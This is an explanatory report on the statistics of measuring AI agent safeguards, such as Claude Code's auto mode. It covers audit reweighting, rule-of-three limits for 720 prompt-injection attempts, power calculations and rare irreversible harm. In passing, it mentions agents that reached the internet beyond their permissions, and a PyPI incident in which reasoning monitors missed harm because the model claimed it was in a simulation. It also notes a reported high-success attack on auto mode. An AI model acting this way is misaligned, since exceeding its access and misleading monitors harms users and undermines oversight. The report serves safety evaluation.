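To avoid verification bias, an audit that checks risky actions more often has to reweight its results, as a holdout does. It also has to check some low-risk actions, since otherwise its estimate would count them all as harmless.

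Suppose a better risk score picks out 10,000 of the allowed actions. The company checks 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 985,900. Each harmful action found in the second group counts as about 197. The next table shows how the result depends on how many of the 20 harmful actions the score puts in the high-risk group.

| Sample of 10,000 allowed actions | Harmful actions found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
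|---|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | 0.2 | 44 |
| Half from the high-risk group, which contains 15 of the 20 | 7.5 | 32 |
| Half from the high-risk group, which contains 19 of the 20 | 9.5 | 15 |
| All 20 are in the high-risk group | 10 | 4 |

With 15 of the 20 harmful actions in the high-risk group, the audit finds far more harm than a simple random sample would, but its estimate of the total is still poor. In about 39 audits out of 40, the low-risk sample would contain none of the other 5 harmful actions, and the estimate would be around 15. In the remaining audit, finding one harmful action in that sample would add 197 to the estimate. The company can trust its estimate for the high-risk group, but it needs other evidence about the low-risk group.

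Anthropic's second search for break-ins divided the work in a similar way, on a much larger scale. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish how reliable it was. A search with a 50% chance of recognising each incident would still find all four one time in 16. The search was also limited to harm that involved the internet. Weighting cannot correct for records that had no chance of being selected, as the overlooked runs in July showed.

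Auditors, whether people or models, should judge an action by what it did, not by how the agent explained it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and these monitors missed the PyPI incident. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

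Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real Claude Code sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on the severity scale described earlier and on a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (severity 7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

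Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the number of flagged sessions can differ between the modes. If they were shares of all sessions, and the two groups were otherwise alike, auto mode would have prevented 62% of the serious harm that occurs under manual approval. But suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 63 of the flagged auto mode sessions (2.4%) would contain serious harm, so auto mode would have prevented none.

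Such a difference is plausible because Claude works longer without interruption in auto mode, so a session may contain more actions that could trigger a flag. If the pipeline also flags sessions because auto mode blocked something, it adds sessions in which the harmful action never ran, which lowers the percentage. If the pipeline instead flagged fewer auto mode sessions, the true difference would be larger than the published one.

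Flags are also an imperfect measure of harm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a comparable system, warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. To compare the modes properly, Anthropic would need the number of flagged sessions in each and a random sample of unflagged ones. The article gives neither, nor the counts behind its percentages. If each mode had 1,000 flagged sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 2 to 6 percentage points. With 100 each, it would be about −2 to 10, so the difference could be due to chance.

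The grader's mistakes could make the difference look smaller or larger than it is. If the grader caught 90% of serious harms and wrongly reported harm in 2% of sessions without any, regardless of mode, the true rates would be about 4.9% and 0.5%, a much greater contrast than the published one.

But the grader may miss a larger share of the harmful actions in auto mode than under manual approval. Auto mode has already blocked many of the actions that a model would flag as dangerous. The harmful actions that remain are the ones its classifier missed, and another model may miss them too. Under manual approval, more of the obvious ones remain for the grader to find. This difference would exaggerate auto mode's advantage.

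The scale for explicit requests could have a similar effect. A user in a manual session can approve a deletion with one click, while a user in auto mode usually has to ask in writing for a blocked deletion to go ahead. The same deletion could therefore count as unrequested in a manual session and requested in an auto mode session.

Users also chose their mode, because auto mode did not become the default until 14 August. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and some users, like Kunsman at Gusto, switch auto mode off for that work. Manual sessions may therefore include more tasks that could cause serious harm. Suppose that in both modes, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on production systems and 1% of other flagged sessions. If production work made up 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions,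 the rates of serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested. That is slight evidence against this explanation, because minor harm can happen in any kind of work. Auto mode could also have looked worse than it is if users who trusted it gave it longer and more ambitious tasks.

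Auto mode probably reduces the serious harm that gets through, compared with manual approval by the average user. The main evidence is the experiment with paid testers, which compared both on the same commands and found that auto mode did better by a wide margin. The flagged sessions add only modest support, and we can't use them to estimate how large the reduction is.

The change of default on 14 August offers a better comparison because it moved many people to auto mode who had not chosen it. Anthropic could audit random samples of sessions from the weeks before and after the change, drawn from everyone on the affected plans who had never set a default. It could make the same comparison for Enterprise users, who still had to opt in, to account for new models and other changes that month. Sessions from both periods would need the same number of days for harm to surface, or the more recent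 ones would look safer than they were.

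## How much data rare, irreversible harm requires

A well-designed comparison, such as one of sessions before and after Anthropic changed the default, can still fail because it contains too few harms. The number of actions a company needs to compare depends on how rare the harm is and how much of it the safeguard prevents.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one in five chance of missing it. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how safely models behave when they use tools, had about 252 runs per model in each condition, enough to detect differences of 10 to 13 percentage points with 80% power. In the invented example, the safeguard reduces harm from 105 to 35 per million actions, a difference of 0.007 percentage points.

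### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard faces *n* independent attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 tests without a failure, the limit is 1%. This is roughly the highest risk still compatible with the result, and the actual risk may be far lower. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death.

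### 720 attacks without a success

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test auto mode. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios and did not share them with Anthropic. Outside a test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data. Each scenario ran ten times against each of three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded.

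If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But a model that detects a trick in one of a scenario's ten runs will probably detect it in the other nine. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the limit would be about 4%.

The right limit depends on the claim. A limit of 0.4% is correct for the average success rate on these 72 scenarios, because repeating a scenario shows how often it works. The limit could be as high as 4% for new scenarios of the same kind, because nine more runs of an old scenario may provide little information about a new one.

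Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters. The usual correction divides the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective number of attempts | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
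| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The middle rows are approximate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly. Neither method can estimate ρ from these results, because every outcome was the same. Combining results from the three AI models doesn't solve the problem either, because all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios.

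Observing no events in many trials can be very weak evidence if the trials are clustered, because trials in the same cluster may not be independent. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory. The event of interest never occurred in its 141 trials, but these came from only nine configurations, so the upper limit on the event's rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 42%.

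The 720 attempts also provide little evidence of how much auto mode contributed. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, if attempts are independent, a model without auto mode would resist all 720 attacks about half the time, and all three models would do so about one time in seven. The result is good evidence that the models and auto mode together resist these attacks, but the models alone may account for nearly all of that resistance.

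The same evaluation was more informative about Codex because more of the attacks on it succeeded. With full access, 19.03% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review, which gives a prevented fraction of 69%.

No number of clean tests can limit how often attacks unlike those tested will succeed. Kaur shows that when tests find no harm, the rate of harm in real use could still be anything, unless we assume something about how the two are related. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but attackers can optimise theirs against auto mode. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he claims works 80% of the time.

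### Comparing two rare rates

To show that a safeguard reduces harm, a company has to compare the rate of harm without it, p₁, with the rate with it, p₂. When both are small, the number of actions needed in each group is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The first term is then about 7.85. In the invented example:

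n = 7.85 × 0.000140 / 0.000070² ≈ 224,000 actions per group

Suppose that one harm in twenty is irreversible, and that the safeguard prevents the same fraction of those. The rates of irreversible harm are then 5.25 per million actions without the safeguard and 1.75 with it, and the company needs about 4.5 million actions per group. In both cases, it would expect to see about 24 harms of the relevant kind without the safeguard and 8 with it. The precision of the comparison depends on the number of harms, so rare harms require many more actions.

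The safeguard would have averted about 16 of the 24 irreversible harms. A company that ran this experiment on real systems would have to let those 16 or so happen to measure them.

Smaller effects need far more data:

| Prevented fraction | Harms expected in both groups | Actions per group, all harms | Actions per group, irreversible harms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 67% | 31 | 224,000 | 4.5 million |
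| 50% | 71 | 449,000 | 9 million |
| 33% | 196 | 1.1 million | 22 million |
| 20% | 636 | 3.4 million | 67 million |

If the company randomizes whole sessions, it has to multiply all of these numbers by the design effect, because harmful actions can cluster within sessions. For rare harms, ρ is roughly the chance that, if one action in a session is harmful, another one picked at random from that session is too. With 25 actions per session and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the company needs about 760,000 actions per group for all harms and 15 million for irreversible ones.

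Running the same cases with and without the safeguard can reduce the amount of data needed. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that manage computer networks, replays identical faults in each condition so that researchers can count the faults that did damage in only one condition. This works in a simulation, but a company can't repeat a real user's session.

### The 0.8% of actions that can't be undone

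Most agent actions can't do irreversible harm by themselves, so they provide almost no information about it. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated in February 2026, the 4.5 million actions in each group would include only about 36,000 irreversible ones. Most of those would be harmless, such as ordinary emails to customers.

That estimate comes from nearly one million tool calls made between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic sampled them at random from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude labelled the calls, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data, though they checked the method on internal data where they could. The sample covers one provider and gives more weight to agents that make many calls.

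With so many calls, chance could move the 0.8% by only about 0.02 percentage points either way. Labelling mistakes matter much more. If Claude had wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, half of the calls in the 0.8% would be errors.

A company that could reliably recognise irreversible actions would have to check the outcomes of only 36,000 actions per group instead of 4.5 million. Collecting the data would still take just as long, because its agents would have to take all 4.5 million actions.

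### How far automated cars would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how many miles automated cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their results for 95% confidence were:

| Goal | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---:|---:|
| Show that the death rate is no higher than the benchmark, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
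| Estimate a death rate equal to the benchmark to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show that cars with a 20% lower death rate are safer, with 80% power | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first figure follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The third figure shows why power matters. Kalra and Paddock found that a 20% difference would be statistically significant after 5 billion miles if the number of deaths exactly matched the expected number. But chance would push deaths above that number about half the time, so the power would be only 50%.

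*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like these use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the 11 billion mile figure, because about 99 people would die over that distance. It matters more in the invented example, which has only 24 and 8 harms. An exact test there would need somewhat more than 224,000 actions per group.

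Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone. Agents produce data much faster than cars do, but each method that requires less data has a drawback.

### Testing more of the risky work

In a test environment, a company can choose which tasks its agents do. Suppose a tenth of its ordinary work accounts for 90% of its irreversible harms. The company can make that work a larger share of the test, then use importance weighting to estimate the rate of harm in ordinary work. This method weights each result by that type of task's share of ordinary work divided by its share of the test.

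| Share of the test that is risky work | Weight of a risky action | Weight of any other action | Actions needed per group |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10%, as in ordinary work | 1 | 1 | 4.5 million |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 4.5 million |

Raising the share of sampled actions that come from risky work from 10% to 50% cuts the data required by almost two-thirds, but raising it to 90% brings the requirement back to where it started. At 90%, the sample includes so few actions from the other work, each weighted so heavily, that a single harm among them can change the total a lot. The company also has to know which work is risky. If it studied only the risky tenth of the work, it would need about 500,000 actions per group, but it would learn nothing about the 10% of harm that occurs elsewhere.

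Testers can also start an agent partway through a dangerous task instead of waiting for it to get there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 tests. These results give 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure in real use sends it back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress after a failure.

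This approach assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step when it gets there by itself than when testers put it there. The tests can't check this assumption. An agent that has spent an hour learning about a system before it reaches the third step may well do better than one that testers start there.

### Pooling, prior information and early stopping

At a million actions a month, the company in the invented example would need nine months to collect two groups of 4.5 million actions. Ten such companies pooling their data would need less than a month, but they would have to agree on what counts as irreversible harm, look for it equally hard and share records that their lawyers may want to keep private.

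They should also randomize within each company. If five companies used the safeguard and five didn't, there would be only ten units to compare. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters (here, companies) for standard methods. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

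Prior information can help most when no harm has been observed yet. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on scans. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors initially expect a similar risk from the new agent and are 95% sure that it is below 0.75%, the upper limit given the same data is 0.11%.

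That is 16 times lower than the rule of three's limit, and the improvement comes entirely from the doctors' initial beliefs. If the new agent is dangerous in a way the old one wasn't, the doctors will be too confident. A company that assumes a new model will behave like the last one runs the same risk.

If a company tries to be cautious by assuming the highest plausible rate of harm without a safeguard, it will overestimate how much harm the safeguard prevents. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the full range of plausible risks and how likely each is.

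Sequential tests let researchers check results as they come in and stop early. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials at the same power. Even a 32% saving would leave about 3 million actions per group in the comparison of irreversible harms, but stopping early would also spare some users a harm. The stopping rule has to account for the repeated checks. If a company ran an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches and stopped at the first significant result, its false-positive rate would be about 14%. Harms that surface late also cause a problem, because they always make the most recent batch look safer than it is.

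### Milder harms as stand-ins

Milder harms are more common, so a company could measure those and assume the result applies to severe ones. In the invented example, counting all harms instead of only irreversible ones reduces the data needed by a factor of 20. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to Kalra and Paddock, Bishop (2016) suggests counting crashes instead of deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, this would require 1.6 million miles without a crash, compared with 275 million without a death.

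This works only if the safeguard prevents the same fraction of mild and severe harms. Bishop argues that this holds for cars because driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal. But automated cars could have fewer minor collisions and just as many fatal ones. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, and those crashes might be unusually severe.

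The assumption can be wrong without any sign in the total. Suppose that 100 of the 105 harms in the invented example are reversible and 5 are irreversible. The safeguard reduces the reversible harms to 30 but prevents none of the irreversible ones, perhaps because they happen through file edits that it never reviews. The total still falls from 105 to 35. A company that used the total as a stand-in for irreversible harm would wrongly conclude that the safeguard prevents two-thirds of it.

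Planting severe and mild actions separately would help test the assumption. If the safeguard catches 90% of mild actions and 40% of severe ones, the stand-in is clearly unsuitable. Equal catch rates would support the assumption, although agents might still be more likely to find another route to one kind of harm than to the other.

### When a few events carry most of the loss

The average loss per harm can be badly misleading when a few harms are enormous. Suppose that 999 harms in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $10 million, so the true average is about $11,000. With 35 residual harms a month, the company in the invented example would see 420 in a year. There is a 66% chance that none of them would be a $10 million loss, and the average for the year would then be $1,000. With exactly one such loss, the average would be about $25,000. Either figure would be far from the true average,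 even if the company's records for the year were complete.

Measuring the loss prevented is therefore much harder than counting the harms prevented. If L is the loss from one harm, the number of actions needed rises by a factor of:

average of L² / (average of L)²

With these costs, the factor is about 830. To detect a two-thirds reduction in total loss, the company would need about 185 million actions per group instead of 224,000, because it would effectively be counting only the $10 million losses.

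Real losses may have no fixed maximum. In many fields, the chance of a loss greater than *x* falls roughly as a power of *x*:

P(L > x) = (x₀ / x)ᵃ

where x₀ is the smallest loss and *a* determines how quickly large losses become rare. If *a* is 1.1, the largest 1% of losses account for about two-thirds of the total, and the average loss is 11 times the smallest. If *a* is 1.3, the average is only 4.3 times the smallest. A company with a few dozen recorded harms could not tell these two cases apart. If *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses keeps growing as the company collects more data.

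Averages across many users can hide the same problem. Anthropic warns that its reassuring overall figures can obscure the riskiest uses of agents. For example, a company whose agents mostly edit code could have a very low average risk even if one agent can access its payment system. The company can learn more about that agent's worst possible loss by checking the agent's permissions, spending limits and backups than by averaging a million other actions.
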